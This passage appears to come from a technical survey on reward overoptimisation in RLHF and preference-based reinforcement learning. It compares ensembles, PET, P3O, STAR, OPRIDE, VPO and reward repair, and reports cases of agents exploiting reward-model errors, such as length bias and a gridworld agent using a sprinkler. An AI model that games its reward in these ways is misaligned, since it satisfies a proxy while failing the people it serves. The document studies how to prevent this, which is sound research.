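With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and performance then fell significantly. In these experiments, a little caution in both the reward model and the policy worked better than a lot of caution in the policy alone.

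### When every model makes the same mistake

The models in an ensemble may all overrate the same response. Taking the lowest score protects the agent only if at least one model doesn't overrate it. Subtracting the variance of the models' scores doesn't help if all five overrate the response by the same amount, because the variance is then zero.

In the earlier example of a thousand equally good behaviours, an agent using one reward model picks a behaviour that is overrated by 3.24 points on average. If the agent uses the lowest score of five models with independent errors, this average falls to about 0.8. It is about 1.9 if half the variance of each error is shared by all five models, and it stays at 3.24 if the models always make the same error.

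The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors. Coste and colleagues started every member from the same pretrained model and trained it on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. If labellers tend to prefer long answers, for example, all five models will probably learn to reward length, and their agreement will make the mistaken reward look reliable.

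The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. PPO still overoptimised the lowest of five scores when it had no KL penalty, which would be surprising if at least one model had usually rated the bad responses correctly. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not eliminate it. The paper describes the success of such methods in standard settings as modest. Both findings are consistent with the objection, but neither shows how much of the remaining problem comes from shared errors.

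### Training the reward model against its own best response

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning, or PET, doesn't need an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model, look for the responses it rates highest and lower their scores as far as the comparisons allow. The objective is:

min over r, max over π { V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β L(r) }

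V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to the responses of policy π, and L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. The policy is trained to maximize how far its score exceeds the reference policy's, while the reward model is trained to reduce that gap and still fit the comparisons. A larger β gives the comparisons more weight and makes the reward model less pessimistic.

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. PET avoids this by considering only best-of-n policies. Among these, the one that scores highest under r is simply the one that uses r to pick its responses, so the algorithm never has to train a policy. Each step has three parts:

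1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses and keep the one the current reward model rates highest.
2. Draw a response from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the gap between the two scores while still predicting the human choices.

This resembles the penalty in Conservative Q-learning, and adding a constant to all rewards again changes nothing.

A simple case shows how the data limit the pessimism. Suppose a prompt has one rival to the reference response, labellers have compared the two 100 times, and the rival won 73 times. Let d be the rival's lead in the reward model. If best-of-n sampling always finds the rival, the objective is:

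d − β [ 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d) ]

where σ is the logistic function. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 0.73 − 1/(100β). An ordinary fit gives a lead of 0.99, but with β = 0.1 the predicted win rate falls to 63% and the lead to 0.53. After 1,000 comparisons with the same proportion, the lead is 0.94. The deduction shrinks as the data grow, although nobody has estimated the uncertainty. If labellers had never compared the two, nothing in the loss would stop the rival's score from falling until it was no longer the highest.

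Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling on the resulting reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward. The bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5.

PET was tested on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with human summaries, using language models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each generated summary was better than the human one. With best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen using the PET reward won 39.2% of these comparisons, while those chosen using the ordinary reward won 32.0%. PET also did better with 16, 32 and 128 samples.

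The experiment used PPO to test whether the KL penalty is still necessary. The table gives the win rate against human summaries, with the final KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| PET | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the one trained on the PET reward did not. This is the clearest evidence here that caution in the reward model can replace caution in the policy. It is weaker evidence that the replacement is better, because the PET policy scored 40.8% without a penalty, only slightly more than the 40.2% the ordinary policy scored with one. Using both kinds of caution gave a lower score than using either alone, whereas Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty helped.

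A judge preferred PET's summaries to those of six alternatives between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The gain was larger on IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review with positive sentiment. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. But that score measures only positive sentiment, so it wouldn't detect continuations that had become repetitive or strange.

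The theorem doesn't explain why PPO worked so well with PET. Best-of-64 sampling can move a policy only about 3.2 units of KL divergence away from the one it samples from, while PPO moved 114 away. So fine-tuning didn't directly lower the scores of most responses that PPO could reach. The lower scores must have generalised to them, which might not happen with larger models or longer training.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, a later version of the paper, reports in its abstract that PET greatly reduces the reward model's bias towards long responses. An ensemble of five models that all favour length would miss this bias, because the models would agree with one another. PET lowers the score of whatever the search finds, so it could correct the error if the comparisons permit a lower score. If the labellers themselves preferred long answers, fitting the comparisons would work against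 the correction.

### Pessimism about preferences

Gupta and colleagues apply a similar idea during policy training. Their method, P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization), uses a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. Unlike a single score per response, such a model can represent cyclic preferences. Each step updates the policy to win more comparisons against an average of its own recent versions, and updates the preference model so that the policy wins fewer. A penalty keeps the preference model close to the one originally fitted to human choices. A variant, PRPO, does the same with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

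Caution about preferences, unlike caution about rewards, can backfire by pushing an agent toward responses the data doesn't cover. Suppose people always prefer response A to response B, and nobody has compared response C with either. A pessimistic reward model would give C a low score, and the agent would choose A. But suppose the agent instead maximizes the win rate it can guarantee against any opponent, under any preferences that fit the data. If it always chooses A, it can't guarantee any wins, because the opponent can choose C and people might always prefer C to A. If it chooses A and C half the time each, it wins at least a quarter of comparisons, which is the most it can guarantee. Caution therefore makes the agent choose C half the time, even though the data includes no comparisons with C.

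Restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well fixes this, and the agent then chooses A. Gupta and colleagues prove that the restricted method produces a policy that people prefer to any well-covered alternative at least half the time, minus an error that depends on the coverage. In their language-model experiments, they switched off the term that enforces this restriction because the reference policy was similar to the policy that generated the data.

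The experiments tested a 770-million-parameter policy on TL;DR summarisation and an 8-billion-parameter policy on helpful dialogue. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning method, and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, judged the results. On summarisation, both pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, reached a higher win rate than the baselines and kept it as training continued, while DPO got worse. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA was rated about as highly as the pessimistic methods, but its answers and REINFORCE's were 40–50% longer than theirs. REINFORCE also formatted nearly every answer as a list. When answers were judged on both helpfulness and conciseness, the pessimistic methods did much better than Nash-EMA.

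These results support pessimism, but they do not show that it makes a KL penalty unnecessary, because both objectives still contain one. P3O also outperformed PRPO, so part of its advantage probably came from using a preference model.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot tell apart

PPO usually applies the KL penalty as a deduction from the reward:

R(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This penalty depends on how much more often the policy produces a response than the reference policy does, not on the human comparisons. If the policy has made two responses more common to the same degree, the penalty is the same for both, even if people have compared one a thousand times and have never seen the other.

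For example, suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. With β = 0.2, the best policy under the penalty produces it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.8% of the time. The larger penalty limits the harm if the high score is a mistake, but if the score is right, it usually keeps the agent from giving an excellent answer.

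The penalty also limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. In the summarisation experiment of Gupta and colleagues, REINFORCE produced overlong summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O or PRPO did. A policy can also improve a great deal while moving far from the reference.

The penalty takes little compute and needs no estimate of uncertainty, so it works even when every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. Coste and colleagues needed it to remove the overoptimisation that remained after they used cautious scores. The penalty makes sense as protection against errors that nobody has located, but a larger one is a poor substitute for a better reward model.

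### A margin and a cautious value estimate

In robotics, errors in the value function usually add to those in the reward model. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately. It keeps the reward model from becoming too confident and applies pessimism in the policy and value function. This is a different group from the one that developed count-based optimism.

The overconfidence arises because people rarely judge the same pair of segments twice. If someone prefers A to B once, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training pushes the lead towards infinity. STAR replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and the label 0 with ε. The loss is then lowest at a finite lead:

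lead = log[(1 − ε)/ε]

This is 4.6 when ε is 0.01 and 2.2 when ε is 0.1. The change shrinks the reward gaps between behaviours without lowering the reward for unfamiliar behaviour relative to familiar behaviour, so it isn't pessimistic. It can also make truly large gaps look too small. The best ε was larger for tasks with few comparisons than for tasks with many.

For the pessimistic part, STAR trains a second value function that considers only actions the agent has already tried. It values the next state by a soft maximum over those actions:

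T log mean[exp(Q/T)]

If the tried actions have values 1 and 3, the result is 2.4 with T = 1. It approaches the average of 2 as T grows and the maximum of 3 as T shrinks. An untried action can't affect the result, even if it is overrated. STAR uses these cautious values to build a reference policy that favours actions with high values, and penalises the agent's policy for departing from that reference. This works like a KL penalty, but the reference policy improves as the agent learns.

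Bai and colleagues prove that the cautious values never exceed ordinary Q-values in small environments, and that the two are equal once the agent has tried everything. The guarantee, like that of Conservative Q-learning, concerns the learned reward and doesn't correct errors in it.

The researchers tested STAR on six simulated robot tasks, using 100 to 4,000 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. STAR reached 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for Meta-Reward-Net and 53% for PEBBLE, the method on which STAR builds. On a running task, STAR overestimated the true values by 7%, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for another baseline. The researchers calculated the true values from the true reward, so these overestimates include errors from both the reward model and the value function. They are also meaningful only if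 the learned and true rewards have the same zero and scale.

STAR's results were less striking on fixed datasets with real human preferences. In the paper's table, its average was 5% above the strongest earlier preference-based method on maze tasks and 3% above it on walking and hopping tasks. On tasks that involve lifting and moving objects, STAR scored 77.0 and an earlier method scored 79.3. The paper nevertheless claims a 29.7% improvement over the state of the art on these datasets.

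An experiment that removes each part gives the most useful result for deciding where to put the caution. Its scores are returns for Cheetah Run and success rates for the other two tasks.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete STAR | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without the reward margin | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the cautious values | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
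| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

Removing the cautious values did more harm than removing the margin on all three tasks, though removing the margin also did substantial harm. This fits the view that the reward model should be as accurate as possible and the pessimism should go elsewhere. It doesn't show that a pessimistic reward model would have done worse, because no version tested had one.

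### Discounting an uncertain future

In *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns from a fixed dataset of behaviour and can ask for only ten comparisons of that behaviour per task, so the reward model is bound to have large errors. The method leaves the model's rewards unchanged and gives later rewards less weight where the agent's value estimates are uncertain.

The algorithm trains several value functions, each on a different reward model. If their estimates for an action vary more than those for most other actions in the same batch of data, the algorithm lowers the discount factor for that step, for instance from 0.99 to 0.7. This makes actions with less certain consequences look worse. If an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 100, the action is worth 1 + 99 = 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 1 + 70 = 71 with a discount factor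 of 0.7.

Lowering the discount factor works as caution only if the values are positive. If the reward were −1 and the next state's value −100, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 would raise the action's value from −100 to −71 and make the uncertain option look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. But a developer who used the method with rewards centred on zero could get caution in some states and optimism in others.

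OPRIDE also chooses which questions to ask. It looks for the two trajectories for which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value. Choosing by ordinary ensemble disagreement may lead to questions about behaviour that no good policy would use, while this rule favours questions whose answers could change the agent's choice.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten MetaWorld tasks. The best baseline averaged 57.0, and Preference Transformer, which uses a more elaborate reward model, averaged 31.4. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and the best baseline averaged 52.8.

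The researchers also compared versions of the method on seven MetaWorld tasks. The table leaves out one version, which chose questions by ordinary disagreement. PDS is an earlier method from some of the same researchers, and it seems to subtract a penalty from the learned reward itself.

| Task | Preference Transformer | PDS, random questions | Lower discount, random questions | OPRIDE (lower discount, chosen questions) |
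|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| Button press | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 78.5 |
| *Average* | *45.8* | *46.6* | *58.1* | *83.5* |

Lowering the discount factor raised Preference Transformer's average score by about 12 points, and choosing the questions well added another 25. The choice of questions accounted for most of the gain on five of the seven tasks. When a developer can collect only ten comparisons, choosing the right ones evidently matters more than how the agent handles the remaining uncertainty.

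If PDS does penalise the reward, its column is the closest thing to a direct comparison between caution in the reward model and caution in the policy and value function. The lower discount factor scored 11.5 points higher than PDS on average, and PDS was hardly better than no caution. But this is one reward penalty on seven tasks, in a paper that proposes the alternative, so it is weak evidence about methods such as PET.

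Yang and colleagues also ran the same offline algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere. It scored 57.5 on the object-pushing task, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 and far above the 16.7 that Preference Transformer achieved with ten comparisons. An offline algorithm that stays near the data can do well by imitating good behaviour in it, and a badly fitted reward may only make it perform worse. On sweeping, though, the zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE 78.5, so the learned reward clearly helped. Experiments on fixed datasets need this zero-reward control before anyone credits the reward model with a good result.

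### Does a more conservative starting policy backfire?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the case for caution altogether. It reports that a language model whose initial training was more conservative exploited a reward model more in later online training.

They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, using DPO on the UltraFeedback comparisons. The versions used β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where β sets how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its reference. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

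Their measure of damage starts with the gap between the two scores, each divided by its own starting level:

gap(t) = proxy(t)/|proxy(0)| − true(t)/|true(0)|

The gap totaled 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 when summed over all training steps where it was positive. The most conservative policy had the largest total.

This doesn't count against pessimistic reward models, because the experiment didn't test any. The agent maximised the mean of the ensemble, which is not a conservative score, as Coste and colleagues point out. Only the constraint on the policy varied. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the policies exploited responses on which the reward models disagreed. If so, subtracting the disagreement from the reward might have helped.

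The result is weak evidence against constrained policies. With three settings and no reported repeats, the totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The weight of the KL penalty during online training also rose with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the initial training.

The measure is also unreliable. Because it divides by the starting score, the result depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. A rise from 0.1 to 1.1 counts as a 1,000% increase, but it would count as about 10% if every score were 10 points higher. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. That could happen if the measured accuracy started at zero and later reached about 36%, because the formula would then divide by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Such a run would have improved at mathematics, and its negative gaps would add nothing to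 the damage total. The ranking of the three policies may therefore partly reflect where their scores started.

The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve. But the three policies had almost identical measured randomness before online training, and the most conservative one became slightly more random during it. The proof in the paper's appendix also contradicts the explanation, because it shows that randomness rises with β.

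A more informative experiment would start all three policies with the same online penalty, repeat each run several times and report the accuracy directly. Running it with both the mean score of the reward models and their lowest score would also compare caution in the reward model with caution in the policy and value function.

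## Ways to set the degree of optimism

Wherever developers apply caution or optimism, they must also choose how much. They usually set the amount with one or two numbers, and a small change in these can change which behaviour the agent learns. The most direct control adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate. Other controls act while the algorithm fits the reward model and don't need an explicit estimate of the uncertainty.

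### Adding a multiple of the uncertainty

Write r̂(τ) for the estimated return of a trajectory and u(τ) for its uncertainty, both measured from the same reference behaviour. The agent maximises:

score(τ) = r̂(τ) + k × u(τ)

The optimism coefficient is k. A positive k makes the reward model optimistic, a negative k makes it conservative, and k = 0 leaves the estimate unchanged. The pessimism guarantee described earlier uses k = −1 and requires u to be at least as large as the true error.

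Suppose an agent can learn three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Estimate | True return | Score at k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −0.6 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 5 ± 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Good | 7 ± 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Junk | 9 ± 8 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| *Agent picks* | | | *junk* | *junk* | *good* | *mediocre* |

Junk outscores the good behaviour when 9 + 8k > 7 + 3k, or k > −0.4. The good behaviour outscores the mediocre one when 7 + 3k > 5 + 0.5k, or k > −0.8. The agent therefore learns the good behaviour only if k is between −0.8 and −0.4. It learns junk if it uses the estimates as they are (k = 0), and the mediocre behaviour if it is fully cautious.

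At k = −1, the pessimism guarantee limits the agent's loss to twice the uncertainty about the best behaviour, or 6 points, because no estimate is wrong by more than its uncertainty. The agent actually loses 3. The formula for partial caution from Buckman and colleagues gives a limit of 8 points at k = −0.6 and 11 at k = 0. The guarantee is therefore strongest at k = −1, even though the agent does better at k = −0.6.

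The estimates allow a return of 4 to 10 for the good behaviour and 4.5 to 5.5 for the mediocre one. Choosing the mediocre behaviour therefore improves the worst case by half a point but lowers the estimated return by 2 points. This trade-off isn't a flaw in the proof, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do.

With comparison data, u has to describe the uncertainty about a difference. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write the optimistic rule as a search for the policy with the highest upper limit on its lead over a comparator, typically the previous policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* uses a theorem to set the size of the uncertainty bonus and extends such rules from the KL penalty to other measures of distance between policies.

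### Rewarding a fit for the value it promises

Many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well. An algorithm can choose among them by the score each model gives its own best policy, favoring high scores to be optimistic and low scores to be cautious. Kumar and Becker proposed an optimistic version for control problems in 1982. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to human comparisons and added the cautious version. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the method as a response to standard RLHF's neglect of reward uncertainty.

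The method, VPO, fits the reward model r with this objective:

minimise ℓ(r) − s × α × J*(r)

Here ℓ(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the comparisons, and J*(r) is the highest average score that any policy could get under r after the usual KL penalty. The sign s is +1 for online learning and −1 for offline learning, and α sets the strength of the extra term. Together, s and α serve the same purpose as k. The extra term can change a reward a lot if the comparisons leave it uncertain, but very little if they determine it precisely, because changing it would then raise ℓ a lot.

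For example, suppose a prompt has a familiar response with a reward fixed at 0 and a rival with an unknown reward d. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. Labellers have compared the two 100 times, and the rival won 73 times. Then J* is log[(1 + e^d)/2], and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives:

σ(d) = 73 / (100 − s × α)

where σ is the logistic function. The table shows the rival's fitted lead when α is the square root of the number of comparisons, which is the setting in the paper's offline theorem.

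| Comparisons | α | Pessimistic lead | Ordinary lead | Optimistic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The standard error of the lead is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and 0.023 with 10,000. With 10,000 comparisons, the method therefore moves the lead by about 1.6 standard errors in either direction. This is roughly equivalent to setting k = ±1.6, but does not require computing a standard error.

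If the optimistic weight α is too large, the fitted lead grows without limit. This happens here when α is 27 or more, because the rival lost 27 comparisons and each further increase in d then adds at least as much to the bonus as to the loss. A large pessimistic weight can't lower the lead without limit, because J* stops falling once the rival's reward is so low that the best policy ignores it.

### Why the zero point has to be fixed

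The example fixed the familiar response's reward at 0. Li and colleagues proved that without a fixed reward, the optimistic objective changes nothing, because the algorithm can improve it forever by raising all rewards together. The pessimistic objective has the same problem, because the algorithm can improve it forever by lowering all rewards together.

VPO removes the ambiguity with a calibration constraint. The average reward must be zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal:

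E[r(x, y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_cal

The average is over both prompts x and responses y. Comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to the reward for each prompt, but J* also averages over prompts, so one constraint is enough to stop these constants from affecting it.

The constraint also makes the method practical. For the best policy π_r under a reward r, the quantity r(y) − β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response to a prompt. Averaged over prompts, it equals J*(r). Cen and colleagues can therefore take its average under π_cal, where the reward term is zero:

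J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))]

They then train the language model directly, as in DPO. Apart from a constant, the objective is:

loss = loss_DPO + s × α × β × E_cal[log π(y)]

The extra term lowers the probability of the calibration responses in online learning and raises it in offline learning. The choice of π_cal therefore matters as much as the choice of α. If π_cal is the reference policy, the offline term acts as a KL penalty that keeps the model near the reference. If the calibration responses are the answers people preferred, the offline term trains the model to imitate them.

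Cen and colleagues prove that the offline version is pessimistic. It scores each policy under the worst reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting reward, then picks the policy with the highest score. A larger α lets in rewards that fit less well. PET, described earlier, has a similar structure. The paper's online theorem gives a formula for α, but it divides by e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000, so a developer still has to find a useful α by experiment.

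### What happened with different weights

In small simulations with ten actions, learning with a suitable optimistic weight lost slightly more than the plain fit in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. This is consistent with exploration hurting performance early and improving it later.

Cen and colleagues tested the online version of VPO on summaries with a small PaLM 2 language model, and a larger PaLM 2 model labelled the pairs. They compared starting weights of 0.01 and 0.1, which they divided by √(1 + training steps so far). The win rate against the starting model fluctuated more with the larger weight. By the end of training, VPO did better than online DPO, and the larger weight did best in direct comparisons. However, the model that labelled the pairs also judged the results, so the test wouldn't reveal errors in its preferences.

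A second online experiment used Zephyr-7B with UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM as the labeller, much like the COPO experiment described above. The DPO results come from an earlier paper.

| Iteration | DPO, length-controlled win rate | VPO, length-controlled win rate | DPO, MT-Bench | VPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

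Optimism seems to have made little difference in this comparison. VPO led by 2 percentage points on win rate after one iteration, but the lead was gone by the second. Its small advantage on MT-Bench appeared later. The comparison also somewhat favored VPO, because the researchers trained it with two ways of ranking responses and reported the better checkpoint.

For the offline version, the researchers trained three language models on multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after 1,000 training steps, while VPO kept its accuracy through all 3,000. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and reported results for α = 1.

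The offline result doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the calibration responses were the correct answers. The extra term trained the model directly to give those answers, which the DPO loss doesn't do. A fair test would add the same imitation term to DPO, or use the reference policy for calibration. The online experiments have a milder version of this problem. Their calibration responses were the ones the labeller had rejected, so the term pushed the model away from bad answers as well as familiar ones.

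### Subtracting the reference policy's value

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of optimism to tasks with many steps where feedback arrives only at the end. Their algorithm fits a reward function R and a value function f together:

maximise λ f(s₁) − L_Bellman(f, R) − L_outcome(R)

The first term is the value that f predicts from the starting state s₁, weighted by λ. L_Bellman measures how badly f fits R and the observed transitions, and L_outcome measures how badly R predicts the final scores. The agent then acts on f, which is optimistic because the objective favours a high predicted value wherever the data allow one.

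If people compare trajectories instead of scoring them, the objective becomes:

maximise λ [f(s₁) − V_ref(R)] − L_Bellman(f, R) − L_BT(R)

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and V_ref(R) is the average return that R gives to the reference policy's trajectories. All episodes have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward raises both values equally and leaves the bonus unchanged. Without the subtraction, the algorithm could increase the bonus by raising every reward until returns reached the paper's upper limit. VPO fixes the zero point with a constraint instead, but both methods count returns as promising only when they exceed a familiar baseline.

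In each round, the algorithm also collects comparisons against the reference policy. For each h up to the length of the episode, it follows the optimistic policy for the first h steps and the reference policy for the rest, then collects a comparison between this trajectory and one that follows the reference policy throughout. These comparisons show where in the episode the optimistic policy helps or hurts.

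If the function classes contain the true reward and values, the theory makes λ proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept. The number of rounds grows with 1/ε², so λ grows with the square root of the amount of data, as α does in VPO. But the formula contains an unspecified constant. The paper is also theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how sensitive a real agent would be to λ.

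Chen and colleagues warn against fitting the reward first and adding optimism only to the value function. In the worst case, the wrong reward keeps the agent in a region where it gathers no informative data, however many samples it takes. Fitting the reward and value function jointly avoids this problem, but the joint fit is hard to compute because L_Bellman contains its own minimisation.

### Lowering what a hand-written reward overrates

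Sometimes a developer already has a reward function that is roughly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction g from comparisons:

r̂ = r_proxy + g

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) uses people's preferences to correct a hand-written reward. Suppose the hand-written reward gives trajectory A 2 points and trajectory B 5, but people prefer A 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A must then lead by 2.2 points. The algorithm could raise A to 7.2 or lower B to −0.2, and both changes would fit the comparisons equally well.

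The choice affects what the agent does next. Suppose a third behaviour, C, has a rating of 4 under the hand-written reward, and nobody has compared it with anything. If the algorithm raises A's rating, the agent settles on A. If it lowers B's, C has the highest rating, so the agent tries C and people get to judge it.

PBRR assumes that the hand-written reward is usually too optimistic, so it favours lowering B. This is reasonable for many known failures, in which a designer underestimates how much an agent can gain from small rewards or a bug. Although PBRR mostly lowers rewards, it works as a form of optimism because untested behaviour keeps its high rating until people compare it with something. The corrections then remove the overestimates one at a time.

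The loss for g has three terms:

loss = L_BT(r_proxy + g) + λ₁ × mean over D⁺ of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × mean over D⁻ of [g(preferred)²]

D⁺ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward already orders as people do, and D⁻ contains the others. The first term fits the reward to people's choices. The second discourages changes to the rewards of trajectories in pairs that were already in the right order. The third discourages changes to the reward of the preferred trajectory in a misordered pair, so the easiest way to correct the order is to lower the other trajectory's reward. The two penalties also determine the reward's zero point, because they keep part of the reward near its hand-written value.

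In the experiments, both weights are 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. The weights shrink as pairs are added to D⁺, while the Bradley–Terry loss grows with the data, so the assumption of optimism matters less as comparisons accumulate. A weakness of this schedule is that if the hand-written reward misorders nearly every pair, D⁺ stays small and the weights stay high, even though such a reward deserves the least trust.

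Each round trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and compares every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other. A program supplied the preferences using the true reward. The researchers used four tasks in which the hand-written reward is known to go wrong:

| Task | What happens when an agent maximises the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
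|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low, because the reward omits their political cost | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | The agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Self-driving cars block a slip road to keep the average speed high | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

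After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative on three of the tasks, and on the traffic task it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. In later tests with nine runs per method, no alternative did significantly better than PBRR on any task once feedback had begun. PBRR's policies outperformed the reference policy on every task. PBRR performed about as well with a random reference policy, so the reference seems to help mainly by providing contrast. It failed in the gridworld when the starting reward was a random neural network, which contained no information about the task.

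### Which parts of the repair method matter

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the three-term loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. In the gridworld, the reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. People preferred this to standing at the sprinkler, so the ordinary loss raised the reward for watering those tomatoes. The agent then copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes, which is the failure that lowering B is meant to prevent.

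With the three-term loss, other repair methods reached PBRR's efficiency only in the traffic task, so the comparisons with the reference policy also matter. Removing only one of the two penalties affected just two tasks. Dropping the penalty on pairs already in the right order did more harm in the pandemic task, while dropping the penalty on preferred trajectories did more harm in insulin dosing.

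Favouring lower rewards helped most in the insulin task, even though the hand-written reward there violates the assumption of optimism. That reward penalises good treatment for its cost, so it is too low for some of the best behaviour. Perhaps favouring lower rewards helps mainly by keeping the algorithm from overvaluing the reference policy, whether or not the original reward was too high.

The researchers also tested PBRR with starting rewards they describe as pessimistic. In the gridworld, they gave three of the nine tomatoes a negative reward, and PBRR still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons. In the traffic task, they removed the reward for speed, and PBRR repaired the reward function after one round of feedback.

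Their pandemic test is less convincing. It used a starting reward with the penalty for critical cases divided by 20, which raises the reward wherever there are critical cases. Under the paper's definition, this starting reward is optimistic because it is at least as high as the true one everywhere. It underrates lockdowns only relative to behaviour that lets people fall ill. Whether it counts as optimistic or pessimistic depends on the reference behaviour, as it does for any learned reward.

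PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose C turns out to be better than the reference behaviour, and a fourth behaviour, D, is better still but has a hand-written reward of only 1. People prefer C to the reference, and the hand-written reward also ranks C higher, so the algorithm changes nothing and the agent never tries D. The paper gives a similar example and describes a version that explores more when the uncertainty is large. That version's total loss provably grows with √T over T rounds, but it would be intractable on the four tasks, so the experiments left out the extra exploration.

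### Choosing a setting

The sign of k should depend on whether people will judge new behaviour soon. In the three-behaviour example, feedback would move an agent with k = 1 from junk to the good behaviour, while an agent with k = −1 would stay with the mediocre one. Without further feedback, the agent with k = 1 would stay with junk. A developer who collects labels but trains for a long time between batches should probably be cautious during each run and explore in separate trials.

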